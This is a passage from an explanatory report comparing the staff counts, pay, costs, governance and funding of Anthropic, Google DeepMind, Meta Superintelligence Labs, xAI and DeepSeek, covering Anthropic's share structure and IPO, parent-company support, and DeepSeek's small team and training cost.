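| Staff costs | about $0.54 billion | $3.15 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Staff costs as a share of revenue | 46% | 19% | 10% |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |

The staff cost for early 2025 is calculated from the 486% increase that EconoTimes reported. The latest figure comes from Kabir (2026), *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, and may not cover exactly the same items. Even so, Anthropic's spending on staff rose almost sixfold in a year, and its revenue rose so much faster that staff costs became a far smaller share of revenue.

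#### Pay in shares

Most of the staff cost is pay in shares, which uses no cash. Employees receive the shares in stages over several years. Existing shareholders bear the cost because each then owns a smaller part of the company.

Share-based pay made up an estimated 60% to 73% of Anthropic's staff costs in the first half of 2026. It was $1.9 billion higher than a year earlier, so it must have been at least that much. It cannot have been more than $2.3 billion, which is the difference between Anthropic's operating loss and its adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, a figure that excludes share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, share-based pay was about 65% of staff costs in 2025.

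Anthropic linked the increase in pay to the growth of its workforce, which can explain only part of the increase. Staff costs rose 5.9-fold, while the number of employees probably rose about 2.7-fold, so the average cost per employee roughly doubled. Larger share awards are the likely reason, since cash pay rose by only $510 million.

Kabir put the average cost per employee at $106,920 a month for July to September 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year. That figure matches what you get by dividing the total by the 5,300 people employed at the end of the quarter. Fewer people were employed earlier in the quarter, so the true average was probably nearer $1.4 million. This is about half the cost of an employee in OpenAI's London office in 2025.

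#### Why Anthropic still made a loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and then a loss of $567 million in the third. It spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, almost three times the cost of its entire workforce. This compute was much more expensive than the capacity it had booked years ahead. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also recorded a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without this non-cash charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

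Most of the much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year came from Anthropic's convertible notes rather than the cost of running the company. These notes are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to hand over, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss of $72.4 billion.

Cash flow gives a better picture. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after consuming $1.5 billion in the same period a year earlier. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. It had therefore built a workforce of thousands while using only about $10 billion of its investors' money, partly because it paid employees largely in shares.

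### Revenue per employee

Revenue per employee rose 4.7-fold, from $1.4 million for the year to September 2025 to $6.6 million a year later, while the workforce grew more than 2.5-fold.

Revenue grew partly because existing customers spent far more. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention of approximately 900%, according to Rijo. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, so these customers were paying about nine times as much. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier, which suggests that existing customers accounted for most of the growth. Customers pay more without a new contract when their programmers use Claude Code more heavily, and Anthropic needs extra chips but few extra employees to serve the added use.

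Fried reported that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic does not employ the people who maintain these marketplaces. Large companies often already have an account with one of the three suppliers and can add Claude to it.

The ratio could fall as quickly as it rose, because customers can reduce their use of Claude faster than Anthropic can reduce its workforce. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so losing even one would noticeably reduce revenue.

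### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI has been since 2025. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the interests of people the company affects. These duties give directors a legal basis for choosing a less profitable course but do not require it in any particular case.

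It therefore matters more who chooses the directors. Anthropic has five classes of shares, described in the filing and in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Right to share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
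| F | The seven co-founders, through one jointly held share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic has seven directors, three elected by general vote and four by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust is a group of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

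#### Who can outvote whom

The co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes in a general shareholder vote, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined. That percentage does not fall if the company issues more shares or if the co-founders give away their own, as each has pledged to do with 80% of their stake. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they had not had extra voting power before. If most of the co-founders cannot agree, their joint votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The joint vote ends once the group has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days.

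The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, so the co-founders cannot elect a majority by themselves. However, the trust cannot win a general shareholder vote alone. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has general voting rights on those shares.

Employees may decide the outcome of a serious dispute. Mowshowitz read the filing and concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a weaker check than its four seats suggest, because it could be overruled by the people it is meant to supervise. Employees depend on the company for their jobs and much of their wealth, while the trustees have no such interest.

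Employees, however, have reasons to resist a change of direction. Many joined because of Anthropic's focus on safety, and the company warned investors that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to feel it was not living up to its values. Rapid hiring makes employees' views harder to predict. More than four-fifths joined after 2024, when Anthropic was already becoming a large business, and they may care less about its original purpose than the first few hundred did.

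Mowshowitz also argued that the trust would run Anthropic once enough founders had left, but that it looked more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The trust's members in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They have considerable experience running and advising institutions. None is known mainly for AI safety research, though they might still judge safety questions well with expert advice.

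None of these arrangements limits how large Anthropic may become. They protect its leaders from shareholders who want faster growth, but those leaders have chosen to grow quickly.

### The share offering

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the preliminary range of $70 to $78 that EconoTimes had listed earlier. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that this valuation was less than the $2 trillion some had expected, but more than the $1.25 trillion OpenAI was most recently seeking from private investors.

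The offering was the largest in history. It initially raised $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks managing it had used their right to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026), this raised the proceeds to about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares.

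Anthropic sold another $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of them already supplied it with chips or computing capacity. Of the $26 billion, $12.5 billion from Google and AMD replaced financing they had already promised. After fees and payments to other sellers, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, according to Zinner.

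Anthropic's share price fell over its first two days of trading. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. They closed at $88.91 the next day. The fall did not affect the amount Anthropic had raised, but it affected employees, who could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. A public market makes pay in shares more attractive to recruits, since they can see what the shares are worth and eventually sell them. It also makes it easier for long-serving employees to leave, because they no longer have to wait for a private sale to sell their shares.

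The $117 billion Anthropic raised in the offering would cover staff costs for about 17 years at the rate of July to September 2026, even if all pay were in cash. But the company has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, while four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would bring in about $68 billion. Anthropic will therefore have to keep growing, or use the money it has raised, to meet these commitments.

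## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: laboratories inside larger companies

OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise their own money, rent most of their computing power, and hire their own lawyers and sales staff. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI each belong to a larger company that already had some or all of these resources. The three laboratories' staff counts therefore leave out many of the people whose work goes into their models.

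### What a parent company supplies

A laboratory with a parent company needs to own very little itself, as the accounts of DeepMind's British company show. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company spent just over £1 billion on staff that year. Its physical assets were worth £176,000 and were all furniture and fittings, with no data centres or AI chips on its books.

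All of the company's £1,325 million revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research and development. Google promised in writing to support it for at least another twelve months, so it did not have to look for investors.

The parent company also handles sales. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied the job listings of four laboratories in March 2026 and found that sales and related work was the largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They explained that Google DeepMind's listings revealed little about selling because Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models.

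OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how many hires this avoids. Its go-to-market team of more than 700 made up between a sixth and a quarter of its staff. To build a team in the same proportion, Google DeepMind would have to add 1,000 to 1,700 people to its 5,600 employees. This estimate assumes that none of the 5,600 already do such work, and it excludes lawyers, accountants and everyone who builds and runs data centres.

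Google also had users before it had Gemini, while OpenAI had to build its audience from nothing. Google could put its models into Search, which billions of people already used, and promote a separate chatbot to the same people. Pichai and Hassabis report in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026.

### Google DeepMind: a merger, then transfers

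DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google had a second AI research group, Google Brain, based mainly in California. In April 2023 it merged the two into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, who announced the change to staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described the result as a single team "backed by the computational resources of Google" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

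The timing suggests that OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT prompted the merger. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google declared a "code red" after the launch, in late 2022, because it feared for its search business. The first Gemini models came out in December 2023, eight months after the merger. Google therefore gathered a large staff before its major model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic did most of their hiring after theirs.

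#### How many people work there

| Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | over 1,000, DeepMind only | ITPro |
| About March 2023 | 2,500 | The Information |
| March 2025 | 5,600 | The Information |
| September 2025 | about 6,700 | Analysis relying partly on market-research counts |
| March 2026 | 4,013 | Revelio Labs |

The earliest figure comes from ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. The next two come from The Information's organisation chart *Google DeepMind* (2025), which listed 5,600 employees in March 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. The September 2025 version of the chart has the same two numbers, so its later date does not indicate a newer count.

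DeepMind's growth from 2,500 to 5,600 in two years works out to about 1.5-fold a year. The September 2025 analysis, which also produced the doubtful figure of 7,400 for OpenAI, estimated 1.4-fold. Half of its data for DeepMind came from one source, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Both rates are well below OpenAI's 2.1-fold and Anthropic's 2.7-fold.

Even 1.5-fold probably overstates the hiring. The 2,500 figure is for March 2023, a month before the merger, and it is unclear whether it included Google Brain. If it did not, much of the increase came from combining two existing Google teams. Google also moved several product teams into the laboratory over the next two years, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot. An unknown share of the 3,100 additional people therefore already worked for Google, and their transfers did not increase Alphabet's headcount.

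Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives a much lower count and attributes it to DeepMind Technologies Ltd., the British company. That attribution cannot be literally right, because the company's accounts state that other Alphabet companies employ its workforce. Revelio may be counting people who name DeepMind as their employer online, which would miss those who write "Google". The Information's figure is now old, but it is the better guide to the size of the whole laboratory.

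#### What the British accounts show

The British accounts give staff costs but no headcount. The 2022 and 2023 totals below come from the previous year's edition, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, all from Alphabet companies | £1,081 million | £1,527 million | £1,325 million |
| Administrative expenses | £1,010 million | £1,391 million | £1,114 million |
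| of which staff and related costs | | £826 million | £1,012 million |
| of which everything else | | £564 million | £102 million |

DeepMind's staff costs rose 22% in 2024, roughly doubling from £473 million in 2019, a figure reported by ITPro. Pay per person probably rose too, which would mean headcount grew fairly modestly. The merger barely shows in these accounts, and DeepMind told its shareholder that combining the teams had no impact on the British company's operations.

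FutureSearch, a forecasting site, estimates that DeepMind has 1,000 to 2,000 staff in Britain. Dividing the 2024 staff costs by that range gives £0.5 million to £1 million per person. OpenAI's London staff cost an average of £1.1 million each that year. The comparison is loose because the accounts do not make clear exactly whose pay the British company covers.

The last row of the table shows why such accounts are an unreliable measure of a laboratory. Costs other than staff fell by more than four-fifths in 2024, and the company attributed the fall in its expenses to lower charges from the rest of Alphabet. Google probably changed which costs it passed on, since DeepMind's non-staff needs are unlikely to have fallen that much in a year when Google was training several generations of Gemini. Staff make up 91% of expenses in the British accounts because most of the computing bill is recorded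 elsewhere, whereas at Anthropic compute costs almost three times as much as staff.

Outsiders also struggle to estimate DeepMind's chip use. Google divides its enormous fleet of chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) could only give a range for DeepMind's use, with the high estimate about two and a half times the low one.

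#### The 2026 reorganisation

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive. He oversees the development of Gemini, longer-term research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools.

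Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View and made the laboratory less independent. A Google spokesperson disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. The formal reporting line supports the engineers' account, but it does not settle who will decide which research gets done.

Google was also due to move a team of about 90 people working on AI responsibility out of DeepMind in early September and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would lose independence and become less able to spot dangers in new models. Like the earlier transfers into the laboratory, this one would change the laboratory's headcount but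 not Google's.

#### Did the parent help?

Google's resources did not keep its models in the lead. Gemini 3 outperformed all rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 the next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines. Engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected AI coding during 2025 because it was busy protecting search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Anthropic, which sells mainly to programmers, was less likely to make that mistake. A parent company's existing business can provide a laboratory with users and money, but it can also shift research towards that business's needs.

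Staff can also find a parent company's shares less attractive than a stake in an independent laboratory. In one week of June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the AlphaFold protein model, to Anthropic. Employees described colleagues moving to laboratories that had not yet sold shares to the public, in the hope that a listing would make them rich. Alphabet, Google's parent, was already worth trillions of dollars, so its shares were unlikely to multiply as much. Google offered some people large retention bonuses, but staff also complained of burnout and 60-hour weeks.

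Google did give DeepMind time to recover from delays. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well overall without it. Google earns money from search, cloud services and its own chips, so it could keep paying DeepMind's staff through a bad year. By August 2026, Google said it was already training Gemini 4, although it had not yet released Gemini 3.5 Pro. An independent laboratory with the same delays might have lost customers and investors before it could recover.

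### Author counts as a measure of project size

A large company can change a department's headcount by reorganizing, whereas the author list of a technical report names the people credited on a particular project. Google's report on the first Gemini models lists about 1,350 people in its later versions, and its July 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists about 3,300. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 credits about 280 people, when the company had around 375 employees.

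These numbers suggest that well over a thousand people work on a leading model at Google. The number of people on the Gemini 2.5 list equals nearly three-fifths of Google DeepMind's staff of 5,600. Some of those named may work elsewhere in Google, such as on its chip, cloud or search teams. An advantage of this measure is that it includes them, while a count of DeepMind's staff would not.

The main fault of counting the people credited in a model's report is that every name has equal weight. Someone who spent two years designing the training method adds as much to the total as someone who checked answers for a week. Companies also decide whom to credit. Google can easily list thousands of people and may please them by doing so, while another company may name only a core team, or nobody. A list can include people who have since left, and a report on a new model may credit those who built the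 tools for an older one.

The growth in Google's author lists is therefore difficult to interpret. The number of names rose about 2.4-fold in 19 months, faster than the laboratory's estimated headcount. Google may have moved more of its staff onto Gemini, or it may have become more generous with credit. Author counts are most useful for distinguishing a project of hundreds of people from one of thousands, but they don't measure how much labour either took.

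### Meta: a small group at very high pay

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, brought in a new AI leader and reorganised its AI teams after its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that organises people to write and label training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. At the end of the month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the company's AI teams into a new division led by Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

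For $14.3 billion, Meta hired Wang and also received nearly half of a working business. Even so, that sum would have covered all of Anthropic's staff costs for more than two years at the early 2026 rate.

Meta then recruited researchers from its rivals with unusually large pay offers. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size. Both men had an interest in how large the offers appeared. The New York Times later reported that one 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million over four years. That is more than $60 million a year, about as much as 45 average Anthropic employees cost in 2026.

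Google improved pay for some DeepMind staff while Meta was making its offers, according to Nolan. Meta's offers therefore made researchers more expensive for other laboratories too, including those that lost no one to Meta.

#### The cuts of October 2025

Zuckerberg had said that small teams of highly talented people were best for frontier research. This is close to Dario Amodei's argument for "talent density", but Meta acted on it by shrinking an existing organisation. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs. The cuts affected FAIR, its long-standing research group, as well as product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab, which was building the next models and had many of the expensive new recruits.

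Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. This is a benefit, because every extra person on a project is someone else to inform and wait for. CNBC reported that just under 3,000 people remained in the division, so Meta had cut about one in six jobs there.

#### Did the small group replace the large one?

The models that followed give the idea some support. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new division. By August, Artificial Analysis ranked a Meta model above Google's strongest released model, Hill-Smith told Nolan. Meta had gone from a widely criticised release to a competitive one in little more than a year, and had cut staff during that time.

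The comparison with Google is weak evidence of having reached the front, because Google was having a poor year. Its strongest released model at the time was Gemini 3.6 Flash, from its smaller and cheaper line, because Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. The same ranking put models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both been hiring fast, ahead of Google's.

More importantly, Meta never tested a small laboratory working alone. Even after the cuts, TBD Lab had nearly 3,000 colleagues in the same division. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the division was using roughly as much computing power as all of Anthropic, and Meta's engineers built and ran the data centres that provided it. Meta also kept recruiting for data-centre work, and hired three leaders of OpenAI's data-centre programme in April 2026. The earlier Llama models had also involved large teams, and Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 credits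 more than 500 people.

Meta's case suggests that a small group of strong researchers can quickly change a laboratory's direction, and that some of the people around them were not essential to the next model. It offers no evidence that the group could have done the work without the support of a large organisation. There is also no way to know how the old teams would have performed with the same new computing power and another year.

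### xAI: in-house data staff and a merger with SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released its first Grok chatbot that November. There are too few public counts of its staff to calculate a growth rate. Estimates available in September 2025 put its headcount below those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

#### Data staff on the payroll

xAI differed from the others in employing many of the people who prepare its training data. These workers, whom it calls AI tutors, write sample answers, label text and images, and judge the model's responses. Most laboratories buy this labour from outside suppliers, so it does not appear in their headcounts.

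In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 of these workers from a team of roughly 1,500. The company said it was moving from generalists to specialists in fields such as science, finance and medicine. As models improve, generalists find fewer of the models' mistakes, so a laboratory has more use for specialists who can judge difficult answers.

xAI did not give up the arrangement. It was advertising 27 data jobs in March 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings of this kind, according to Denain and Hutcheson. The number of listings does not show how far the team had recovered.

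The practice makes xAI look larger relative to its rivals. A team of 1,500 would have equalled a third of OpenAI's staff in March 2026, but few people on the team would have been building models. The 2025 cuts reduced xAI's headcount by hundreds but may not have removed any engineers. A fair comparison of laboratories by staff would exclude this team from xAI's total or add suppliers' workers to the other laboratories' totals.

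#### From start-up to division

xAI gained a parent in two steps. It bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Musk controlled all three. SpaceX's draft registration statement recasts its earlier accounts as though they had always been one business. SpaceX also took over three xAI share plans, so people who had joined a young AI company now held awards tied to a maker of rockets and satellites.

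X gives Grok an audience and a supply of recent posts, while SpaceX provides money and experience in building large, complicated systems quickly. SpaceX (2026) told investors that its rockets and satellite factories could eventually put AI computing into orbit at low cost, but xAI's models still depended on data centres on the ground.

The prospectus reports AI separately from SpaceX's other businesses. The figures for 2025 come from *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). EBITDA in the table means profit before interest, tax and depreciation.

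| 2025 | Revenue | EBITDA | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets and launches | $4.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Starlink satellite internet | $11.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI, meaning xAI and X | $3.2 billion | loss of $1.2 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Total | $18.7 billion | $6.6 billion | $20.7 billion |

The AI business brought in about a sixth of SpaceX's revenue and took more than three-fifths of its capital spending (money for long-lasting assets such as chips and buildings). Including depreciation of those assets, it made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It spent about $3 for every dollar of revenue, somewhat more than OpenAI's $2.60, even though its revenue includes X's advertising and subscription sales.

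In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX put $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion capital spending into AI, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. At that rate, its AI capital spending for the full year would be nearly two and a half times the 2025 total. Revenue from xAI and X was only $818 million in the quarter, about a third less than Twitter alone had once made in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

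SpaceX could not pay for this out of profit, the way Google and Meta can for much of their AI work. Starlink had about $3 billion left in 2025 after its own capital spending, less than a quarter of what the AI business needed for equipment. SpaceX's cash fell by $8.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its debt reached $29.1 billion. The company then raised $75 billion from its share sale in June. For xAI, the main benefit of joining SpaceX may have been easier access to investors' money.

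SpaceX also rents out computing capacity that it could use for its own models. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for it, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times what xAI and X together earned from January to March. Epoch AI noted that Google is also a customer. SpaceX can profit from chips that run a competitor's model without expanding its research staff. If the rental business keeps growing, SpaceX's spending on AI will become a poor measure of xAI's size.

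xAI's results also weaken the link between staff and model quality. In August 2026 its best model ranked above Google's best released model on the Artificial Analysis index, although earlier counts had given it fewer employees than Google DeepMind. The caution about Meta's ranking applies here as well, because Gemini 3.5 Pro was late.

### The three laboratories compared

The number of employees behind a model lies somewhere between the laboratory's staff and the parent company's, and none of these companies publishes it. Alphabet has about 36 times as many employees as Google DeepMind last reported, but most of them work on search, advertising, cloud services and other products. The number is hardest to estimate for SpaceX, which had more than 13,000 employees in 2023 and has since absorbed both xAI and X.

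| | Laboratory staff | Parent staff | What the parent supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5,600 (March 2025, The Information) | Alphabet: 198,933 (30 June 2026, company report) | Chips, data centres, a sales force, lawyers, profits, and users of Search and other products |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | just under 3,000 (October 2025, CNBC) | Meta: 78,865 (31 December 2025, company report) | Data centres, advertising profits, and users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
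| xAI | No reliable total; about 1,000 data staff after the September 2025 cuts (from Business Insider's figures) | SpaceX: more than 13,000 (2023, before the merger) | Access to investors, data centres, engineering experience, and the users and posts of X |

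## DeepSeek and other laboratories that stayed small

The laboratories described so far either grew to thousands of people or drew on a parent company with tens of thousands. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had only about 200 people when it released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best, and Moonshot, also Chinese, reportedly still has about 300. These cases show that a laboratory can build a strong model while staying small. They are weaker evidence that a small laboratory could build the best model, because DeepSeek and Moonshot could both learn from larger rivals' earlier work.

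### DeepSeek at the release of V3 and R1

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He had earlier founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Until 2026, High-Flyer paid for the laboratory entirely from its own balance sheet, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). The fund also had thousands of AI chips already. DeepSeek could therefore train models without first winning over investors or customers.

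DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. V3 and R1 are both open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

DeepSeek does not publish its headcount. The technical report on V3 credits about 200 people, including some who labelled data or worked on business and legal matters. *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* (姜, 2026) cites a person close to the company who said in June 2026 that the staff had never exceeded 200 and that more than half worked on algorithms. That figure of 200 may be slightly low. According to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万天南, 2026), the report on V4, the model DeepSeek released in April 2026, names nearly 300 authors, including ten core researchers marked as having left. The list could also include interns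 and outside collaborators.

On either count, DeepSeek grew little in the 17 months after R1, while Anthropic's staff grew 5.6-fold in 21 months. DeepSeek had a popular product, since its chat app reached the top of Apple's US download chart within days of R1's release. OpenAI's history suggested that a laboratory grows when a strong model becomes a popular product. DeepSeek had both and stayed small, so the owner's plans must matter too. Liang was not trying to build a large business at the time, and he did not need to because High-Flyer funded DeepSeek.

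#### A flat organisation

DeepSeek's research team had roughly two levels, Liang and everyone else, according to *DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026). Most researchers were young graduates of leading universities. More than a hundred people could share a single technical document, so each could see what the others were doing without going through a manager. This works well for a group small enough to share one document, but a company of several thousand would need some way to divide the document up.

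DeepSeek set no formal performance targets and discouraged overtime. Liang reasoned that people can seldom do more than six to eight hours of good work a day, and that tired researchers make poor decisions that waste computing power. 万天南 reported that researchers could finish their assigned work in about half a day and spend the rest on their own ideas. Liang could assign chips directly to a young researcher's promising idea.

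A small team also loses more when someone leaves. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Luo Fuli left for Xiaomi, Wang Bingxuan for Tencent, Ruan Chong for the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai and Guo Daya for ByteDance. Feng (冯) judged the departure rate fairly low, and ten departures among nearly 300 authors support that. But Guo was a main author of the R1 paper, and a laboratory of 200 has few other people with that experience. Liang told investors in 2026 that failing to keep the team stable was the company's greatest risk.

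### What the $6 million covered

The best-known figure about DeepSeek is the cost of training a leading model, put at under $6 million. The V3 report calculates this by multiplying the hours of chip use in the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
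| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, in which the model learns to follow instructions and solve problems | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so training V3 would have taken about 57 days. Training R1 from V3 cost another $294,000, according to a paper DeepSeek's researchers published in *Nature* in September 2025. Training both models therefore cost about $5.9 million.

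The V3 report states that its total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The total also leaves out salaries, chip purchases and the cost of serving users. Trial experiments are a large omission, because a laboratory must test many ideas to find the few worth using in the final run. The $6 million is therefore the cost of repeating a training run whose method is already known, and is a poor measure of what it cost to run DeepSeek.

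The run was still unusually cheap. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned, but its design, called a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so V3 needed about one-eighteenth as much as a model of the same size that used them all. The saving over a conventional model of equal ability was smaller, because that model would need fewer than 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones.

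*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) takes the figure as proof that scale gives large developers no lasting advantage. Grogan compares it with Dario Amodei's April 2024 forecast that a leading training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, roughly a thousand times as much. But Amodei was describing far more capable future models, while R1 matched a model from 2024. GPT-4 is a closer match. Grogan estimates that it cost $60 million to $100 million to train, so DeepSeek spent about a tenth to a seventeenth as much. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on older chips, so part of the saving came from progress that every laboratory could use.

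### Why DeepSeek began to grow in 2026

In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time. It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the largest outside investors. A second round in the autumn reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that, according to company records, the new investors received 17.3% of a business worth about 615.5 billion yuan. That stake would be worth about 106 billion yuan, so the reported figure is plausible.

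DeepSeek began hiring in earnest between the two rounds. On 25 June it announced plans to at least double the staff of every department (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments*, 2026). An unnamed investor later said that the target was 1,000 people by the end of the year (白鲸实验室, *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人*, 2026).

| Date | Employees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 200 | Authors credited in the V3 report |
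| June 2026 | no more than 200 | 姜 |
| November 2026 | a few hundred | 冯 |
| End of 2026 | 1,000 (target) | 白鲸实验室 |

DeepSeek was probably well short of its target in mid-November. Even if it reached 1,000, it would have less than a fifth as many staff as Anthropic.

#### Engineers before researchers

In September, DeepSeek advertised about 150 more jobs, equal to three-quarters of its reported staff in June. All were in engineering rather than research, according to Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*. The company mainly wanted people with two to ten years of experience, whereas it had previously preferred new graduates.

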